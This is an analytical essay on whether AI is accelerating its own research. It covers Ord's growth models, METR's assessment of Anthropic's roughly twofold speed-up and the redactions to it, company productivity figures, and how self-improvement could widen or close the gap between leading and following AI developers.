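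Ord proves that growth towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability would become infinite, requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero. It must also shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If the second instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

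The size of each gain matters less than how quickly the generations shorten. If they shorten fast enough, adding the same small amount each time is enough to reach infinity in a finite time. Otherwise, that can't happen even if the gains grow explosively from one generation to the next.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. The usual growth equation excludes this case, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it does reach infinity at some date. Ord argues that researchers have neglected the case for this reason, and that it becomes the default once a model includes the length of the loop.

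He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably soon run out if nothing else changed.

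Ord finds it plausible that AI capability will first grow exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, each cycle of improvement would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the cycles couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the system approached some limit.

A takeoff could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and then sped up no further, the world would still get a decade of human-led progress every year. Predicting an explosion requires knowing how short the loop can become, as well as whether r is above 1. He suggests that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

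### The case against an explosion

The models only work if conditions measured over a short period hold across a much larger range. Chan and colleagues' calculation requires r to stay at its current estimate while software becomes about 360 times better on the same hardware. They acknowledge that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year, much slower than in an explosion. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls sustained growth towards an asymptote a strong assumption. Growth in natural finite systems typically slows long before that, producing an S-shaped curve.

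Software progress may also translate poorly into useful ability. Genewein and colleagues describe a case in which each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by the same factor. Effective compute could then grow exponentially while capability rose only linearly.

The speed of a takeoff is hard to judge because it depends on how capability is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale that ranks players, but Ord notes that the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI capability is growing exponentially, or faster, therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

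Another objection is that AI may learn to carry out research long before it can choose what to research. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), fifteen of the researchers interviewed distinguished these two skills and often expected choosing ideas to be harder. One PhD student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance. Most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but machine learning tends to reproduce what is typical in its data. If this is right, choosing ideas could be one of the hard-to-automate tasks that limit the speed of research.

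I find these objections stronger against a long explosion than against a short one.

Genewein and colleagues give reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but they say nobody knows when. A few years of faster progress would be enough to matter to a rival. Change could be large even without a feedback loop. They estimate conservatively that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. If this continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

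### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research, out of 182 they had invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and limits on computing power came up in 11.

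Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections proved false. More sceptical participants replied that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one participant said anyone who raises an intelligence explosion in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

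The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. About one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through referrals and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. The interviews also predate the most recent evidence on automated research by a year.

Eight participants said developments in AI's coding ability, including how long it can work without help, would change their minds. Five wanted a concrete demonstration, such as AI discovering a new algorithm or training a model by itself, and one suggested a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity. All of these could appear before full automation, so they could give earlier warning than a measured acceleration in progress.

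### How much warning each scenario leaves

The best-known early indicator is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do projects that take experts several months.

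The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a slower trend: in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Over two years, this multiplies task length by 40 to 64, compared with 256 if it doubles every three months. Neither trend gives a date for takeoff. Ord points out that even an infinite task length would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

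Once AI does all the research, the amount of warning depends heavily on the scenario. The times below come from the examples and calculations above and assume that someone is measuring progress accurately.

| Scenario | First clear sign | Time left after the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, local takeoff (Yudkowsky) | Possibly nothing outside the project | Little or none |
| Gradual takeoff across the economy (Christiano) | World output grows far faster than normal | Years, or about two in the example where AI output triples annually |
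| Software explosion with r at 3 (Eth and Davidson) | The second doubling ends on day 49 | About a month until the equation reaches infinity |
| Tenfold acceleration (Chan and colleagues) | Progress is twice as fast as today after about nine and a half months | About seven and a half months until it is ten times as fast |
| Loop that shortens until it reaches a floor (Ord) | Generation times fall | Unknown, because it depends on how short the loop can get |

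Early measurements may not show which scenario is under way. In both of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling takes a month. The difference appears only in the second doubling, which ends on day 49 if r is 3 and on day 71 if r is 0.7. By then, the explosive case is more than halfway to its asymptote. Real measurements would be much noisier, and Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion.

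A company or government that waits for proof that a rival is accelerating could therefore have only weeks or months to respond, which may be too little time to build data centres or negotiate an agreement. This gives it a reason to act on forecasts, even though they disagree by years. It could use the time to race harder, but Chan and colleagues argue that because there may be so little warning, governments should prepare ways to monitor and slow automated research before an explosion begins.

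## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Companies and governments can now use evidence as well as forecasts to judge whether the self-improvement loop has started. In August 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, examine how quickly its systems were improving and why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. The assessment covers only one company, and outsiders can check only part of it.

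METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it thought too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

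### Twice the earlier pace

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also gives an overall judgement based on the scores, the interviews and the unpublished data. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They would not have predicted a clear acceleration, because improvements get harder to find and past progress depended heavily on growing compute.

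The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can check the answer. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. The AECI also has no natural unit, so a doubled rate of improvement on it doesn't mean the models' usefulness is growing twice as fast.

Including the unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. These internal models also make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that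 someone who looked only at public models could see it that way.

### How the figure changes under other analyses

METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the scores and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, where 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, which would make its scores more reliable. The first explanation would weaken the main finding considerably, and the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

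A jump in scores can be mistaken for a lasting increase in the rate of progress. A company that starts training a larger model may get a one-time gain and then improve at its old rate. A straight line drawn through scores from before and after the jump will be steeper than the true rate. To test this, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one fits the scores quite well. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence is enough to reject a jump with no acceleration afterwards.

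| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other analyses of the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos plus a faster rate | 1.63 times after the jump |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times |

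All of these are above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is better than the evidence for a doubling.

### How much of it comes from AI

A faster pace could have an ordinary cause, such as more hardware. Anthropic was already improving its models partly by training them with more compute, and the earlier rate includes that effect, so more compute can explain the change only if compute began to grow faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, and its full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and better algorithms. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It states this more firmly than almost anything else in the assessment, but readers cannot see the full calculation.

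METR is much less sure how much of the current acceleration comes from AI. It guesses a majority, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

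So far, AI has sped up AI research mainly through people using it. The growth models with L = kA leave out this partial automation, but according to METR it has already had a large effect. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without human involvement, though they described early signs that it might soon.

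METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears on the dispute over experimental compute, where Whitfill and Wu's estimates supported both sides. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got new information, and it says it may have missed important ones.

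The assessment lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. It may overstate the acceleration if causes other than AI mattered more than METR thinks, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may understate the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

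### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which findings relied on the redacted material. It acknowledges that the public must now trust its judgement more than it considers ideal.

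The missing evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they don't have access to it.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a fuller defence, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others a "roadmap" for going faster, increasing the danger that worries METR. If he is right, the most useful evidence about acceleration would also help rivals most, so a company has both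 a selfish and a public-spirited reason to withhold it.

The timing is another reason for caution. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may value a company more highly if its research is accelerating. That could have made Anthropic more willing to let METR publish evidence of acceleration. However, METR reached its conclusions independently and found that Anthropic's previous public account had understated the acceleration.

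### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed in July

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that research.

METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

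The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because companies attach rules to thresholds. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed it. METR still agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

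Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. She wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against that policy.

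In a May review, METR (2026) had already objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. By November, it was saying that much the same kind of acceleration had probably happened.

### Why twelvefold productivity can mean a twofold speed-up

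Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than METR does. The Indian Express says that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls.

An informal poll may attract the keenest users, and respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without AI. METR had already found the staff survey in the February report weak because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

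Even accurate answers could greatly overstate how much AI speeds up the company as a whole. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and changes nothing else, the week's work takes a little over half a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive overall. That is close to METR's estimate for the company, so the answers don't necessarily conflict with it.

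The gap can widen further if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who makes twelve charts instead of one has twelve times the output, but the extra eleven may be worth very little. Limited compute for experiments can also cancel out some of the time saved.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what a fourfold productivity gain would mean, after Anthropic said it took such a figure seriously. On one straightforward interpretation, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. The article describes a gain of this kind as very unlikely, and says that anyone who believed in it would expect advanced AI much sooner than they otherwise would.

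A controlled experiment would avoid many of these problems, but the experiments so far have had problems of their own. METR's trial in early 2025 had experienced open-source programmers do some tasks with AI and some without, and found that AI slowed them down by 20%. That result is now too old to be much of a guide to current systems. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judge its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably lost people whom AI helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

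### What the companies count

The developers also publish their own measures, mostly of how much work AI does. In May, for example, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. That share alone can't show how much faster the company's research is going. It would be 80% if people wrote a fifth as much code as before and total output stayed the same, but also if people wrote as much as before and total output rose fivefold.

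In September, Anthropic added an index of the AI research that Claude "leads", a label that still allows for human supervision. The company put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models made the ratings. The index comes closer to measuring automation than a count of code does, because it concerns who carries the work forward. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year. Six months of growth from almost nothing is a weak basis for this projection, and the work automated first may also be the easiest.

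OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Its separate goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

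The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI tools a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

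The headcount answer allows a rough comparison with the reports from Anthropic. A team of 100 that would give up 40 people to keep its agents values 60 people with agents as much as 100 without them, so each person with agents counts for about 1.7. If agents made everyone 12 times as productive at everything, the team should be willing to give up more than 90 people. The two companies use different models and asked different questions, and researchers may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even in theory. Still, asking what a team would give up to keep its agents produces an estimate much closer to METR's than to twelvefold.

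### The gap between tests and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known measures make AI look far more capable at real research than it is. He compares OpenAI's internal data with forecasts based on the length of the tasks AI can complete. Between June and October, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly at OpenAI than the original *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict, and the gap keeps widening.

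He blames the tests, which have to use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Real research includes unclear goals, missing information and results that nobody knows how to judge, so an AI that improves quickly on the tests may improve slowly at real research. METR acknowledges that its measurement of Anthropic has the same weakness.

The choice of an 80% success rate affects how slow the progress looks. A company can make good use of an agent that succeeds a third of the time if failures do little harm and are easy to spot. In OpenAI's figures, the tasks agents complete at that rate became about twice as long in seven months. An 80% standard suits work in which someone has to rely on the result without checking it. Full automation would need that kind of reliability, so Naam's evidence is stronger against an imminent closed loop than against a speed-up from AI assistance.

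He also uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Progress at Anthropic may have doubled on well-specified tasks while agents at OpenAI improved more slowly on messy ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's later evidence from public models and add that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

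### A faster pace or a pace that keeps rising

Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year on a capability index. If AI tools give the company a one-off doubling of its research speed, its models will gain 28 points a year from then on. If the acceleration is self-sustaining, the yearly gain might instead go from 28 points to 40 and then 60, even if the company hires nobody and buys no more hardware. The two cases look the same in the first year, when the gain is 28 points in both.

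METR has measured roughly one such year. Its main estimate compares one rate of progress before October 2025 with one rate after it, so it can show that progress sped up but not that it will keep speeding up. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently. If those increases hold up, they would suggest continuing acceleration, though additional staff and machines could be part of the cause.

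In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop can sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the gains that engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents became available.

Research productivity doubles with about every eight points of progress if each point raises it by 9%, or every five points if each raises it by 15%. At the lower rate, the benefit from AI is still large and growing, but not self-sustaining.

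The calculation dates from 15 September, seven weeks before METR published its assessment, so it doesn't include METR's findings. METR's estimate can't replace the 9%, because it measures how fast capability grew, whereas the condition depends on how much each gain in capability helps research. The 9% also relies on gains reported by engineers, so if they overstate the benefit, the true figure is lower.

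The latest reports from Anthropic staff, whose self-reported productivity doubled over "a few months", allow a crude check. According to dprkay, METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so eight points take a little over three months. If "a few months" means three or four, and points on the two indexes are worth about the same, the reports imply a productivity gain of roughly 7% to 10% a point. So even the twelvefold figure, taken at face value, doesn't clearly put the loop above the threshold.

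Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. To find out whether one is coming, they would most like companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency during its eleven weeks there, but a rival trying to work out whether acceleration at Anthropic can sustain itself has only the public version.

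## Whether self-improvement widens or closes the gap between leader and follower

If AI is helping Anthropic improve its models faster, a company a few months behind must judge whether it can still catch up. The argument that self-improvement intensifies the race depends on leads compounding, which can happen in two ways. The leader might stay the same number of months ahead while each month brings a larger gain in capability. Its lead might also grow in months, because its AI helps with research more than the follower's AI does. The lead grows this way only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same stage.

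### A follower three months behind

Suppose the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, three months later. If A(t) is the leader's algorithmic efficiency at month t, the ratio between them is A(t)/A(t−3), the factor by which the leader's software has improved over the past three months. If A doubles every six months, the ratio is 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, and it stays constant for as long as that growth continues.

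If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). With λ at 1 and β at 2/3, the returns to research effort, r, are 1.5, and dA/dt is proportional to A^(4/3). A is then proportional to 1/s^3, where s is the number of months left before A becomes infinite. When the leader has s months left, the follower has s+3, so the ratio of the leader's A to the follower's is ((s+3)/s)^3. Although the lag stays at three months, this ratio rises from 1.95 when the leader has twelve months left to 8 at three months and 64 at one month.

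If β is 4/3 instead, r is 0.75 and dA/dt is proportional to A^(2/3). A then grows as t^3, where t is the time since the curve began, and the ratio is (t/(t−3))^3. The same head start now gives a smaller proportional lead every month, even though AI is still doing all the research.

| Growth of A | Ratio with a three-month lag | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 2^(3/6) | 1.41 throughout |
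| r = 1.5 | ((s+3)/s)^3 | 1.95 with twelve months left, 8 with three, 64 with one |
| r = 0.75 | (t/(t−3))^3 | 2.4 at month 12, 1.5 at month 24, 1.2 at month 60 |

Ord lists the growing gap in the accelerating case among the dangers of self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But these numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured r for a fully automated laboratory and real growth can't reach infinity.

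A ceiling on growth would also limit how long the gap lasts. If software can improve only 1,000-fold from the point where the leader has twelve months left, the leader hits the ceiling after almost eleven months, when it is about 43 times ahead. The follower hits the same ceiling three months later and catches up. The leader is more than eight times ahead for only about three and a half months, so it would have to use that time to gain something more durable, such as hardware or military power.

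A software ratio also doesn't measure relative power. If the ratio is 8, the leader can run eight times as many equally good AI researchers on the same hardware, but a follower with eight times the hardware could run just as many. Countries also differ in what they do with AI. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that China might take a commanding lead over the United States even if their AI systems were equally good, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses.

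### How followers catch up

A follower can learn from the leader's results and avoid approaches that failed, so it doesn't have to repeat everything the leader did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this helps companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

Methods spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes rivals only need to learn that something can be done. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies built reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

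Catching up to a fixed level also gets cheaper. Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of given ability about fourfold a year, so a follower that only wanted to match last year's model would pay about a quarter of the price. He thought the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 roughly fit this trend, since it came close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money. But leaders benefit from better methods too, and he observed that companies spend the savings on training smarter models. Falling costs can therefore help a follower keep pace without narrowing the gap.

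Followers can also train on the outputs of a leader's model, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller models. The evidence on how much compute this saves is patchy. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it.

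Distillation can save much more compute on narrow skills. In one comparison, it cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on a set of difficult science questions, but by orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. This could matter a lot for self-improvement, which depends mostly on the skills used in AI research. A follower might copy enough programming ability to speed up its own work while remaining well behind in everything else. It would probably still need large-scale training by trial and error, which is how models learn to reason across many kinds of task.

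A follower can catch up faster by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It then has the whole model without paying for the training run. It still needs hardware to run the model, and a single theft gives it only the version that existed on that day.

Most other forms of copying involve a delay. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need roughly three months to train a model with it, according to Epoch AI. In the example with r at 1.5, a three-month delay leaves the follower about half as capable as the leader at one point and a sixty-fourth as capable eleven months later. A form of copying that works well at today's pace could become nearly useless during a fast takeoff, unless training runs also got shorter.

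Followers can automate their own research too, and the three-month example assumes that they get the same help from AI as the leader did, three months later. A follower that can't build a good research assistant can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has made public. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. As long as someone keeps releasing models like these, a follower with enough hardware need not fall much further behind the leader in research tools than the best open model is.

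### How far open-weight models lag

The most closely measured gap between leaders and followers is the one between the best closed models and open-weight models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

In the most recent measurement, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index of cyber tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months for an older version of GLM and for DeepSeek V4-Pro. That was down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

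How far followers appear to trail the leader depends a good deal on whether developers can see the test questions. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 sets of tests. Open models are four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones, and the gap has been growing since January 2025. The lag probably looks smaller on public tests because developers of open models train on those questions or on very similar material. Some of the difference may be an error, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, using tests that included two private sets.

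A lead can also shrink in general ability but persist where it matters most. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But when the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber skills, they found them significantly below those of the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model's release is therefore little evidence against Amodei's estimate, which concerned only cyber.

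Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

A follower's lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on an index, a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points. If the frontier's pace then doubles and the lag falls to four months, the follower trails by more than 9 points. AISI saw closed models' cyber skills advance rapidly while the lag was falling, so the shorter lag doesn't show that open models got closer in ability.

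All these figures also measure the gap backwards, as the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. If the leader gains 28 points a year and the follower gains 14, a gap of 8 points is less than three and a half months measured backwards but almost seven measured forwards. If the leader's research had begun to accelerate, the two measures would differ in this way, and the usual one would understate how far behind its rivals were.

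The measurements also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic was using three models only internally, so its lead over open models may have been longer than any public test could show. Developers of open models may also have better systems they haven't released, but nobody has published a comparison.

### How a leader pulls away

If the leader has more hardware, a constant lag can become a growing one. AI labour is the amount of hardware, C, multiplied by A, so in Ord's version of the growth equation, hardware multiplies the speed of progress by C^λ. If λ is 1, a follower with two-thirds of the leader's hardware makes the same progress at two-thirds of the speed.

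Suppose such a follower starts three months behind, when r is 1.5 and the leader has twelve months left. Nine months later, the leader is 27 times ahead, compared with 8 times if they had equal hardware, and the lag has doubled to six months. A difference in hardware that would be tolerable in most industries is enough to make the lead grow both as a ratio and in months.

Actual differences in compute spending are larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models) combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for this, partly because leaders also copy smaller laboratories by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their researchers. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply take the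 leaders' methods.

A shortage of compute might have some benefits, because it pushes companies to look for efficient methods and take risks that would be too expensive at larger scale. DeepSeek has produced several important methods this way. But most of the biggest advances of recent years, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of hardware. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs, which helps the companies that can afford such runs.

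In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that companies were getting "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" gains from using AI in their own research. It expected much larger gains within a few years, which would widen the capability gap even if the hardware gap stayed the same. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that those gains may have come sooner. It doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, because they might have sped up too.

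A leader can also make its work harder to copy by no longer publishing its methods, keeping its best model for internal use, or selling it only to selected customers. Outsiders without access to the model can't train on its outputs. But withholding a model gives up revenue that the leader may need to buy the hardware that keeps it ahead. Secrecy also does little to stop employees from taking the main ideas to a rival.

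### When followers leapfrog

*Preemption, leapfrogging and competition in patent races* (1983), by Fudenberg and colleagues, shows that under some conditions a small head start is enough to end a race, because the follower sees that it can't win and drops out. The race stays competitive if the follower has some chance of leapfrogging the leader. That chance exists when discoveries depend on luck and come in several stages, or when firms can't observe how much their rivals are investing. AI research fits both descriptions, so a company a few months behind has reason to keep going.

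A lead can grow even without a feedback loop. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader in a race of many steps makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder when the gap is small. An early lead therefore tends to grow, although a run of good luck for the follower can reverse it.

In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), Aghion, Harris and colleagues modelled markets where a follower has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake. A little imitation usually increases innovation in their model, because it brings firms level more often, and level firms have a reason to innovate to escape the competition. Too much imitation reduces innovation, because firms gain little from being first.

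These models describe how effort, luck and imitation affect a race, but none includes a technology that does research on itself. Self-improvement would give the leader a direct advantage, because each advance would speed up the next. It would also make early luck more important, since a chance discovery could speed up everything that followed.

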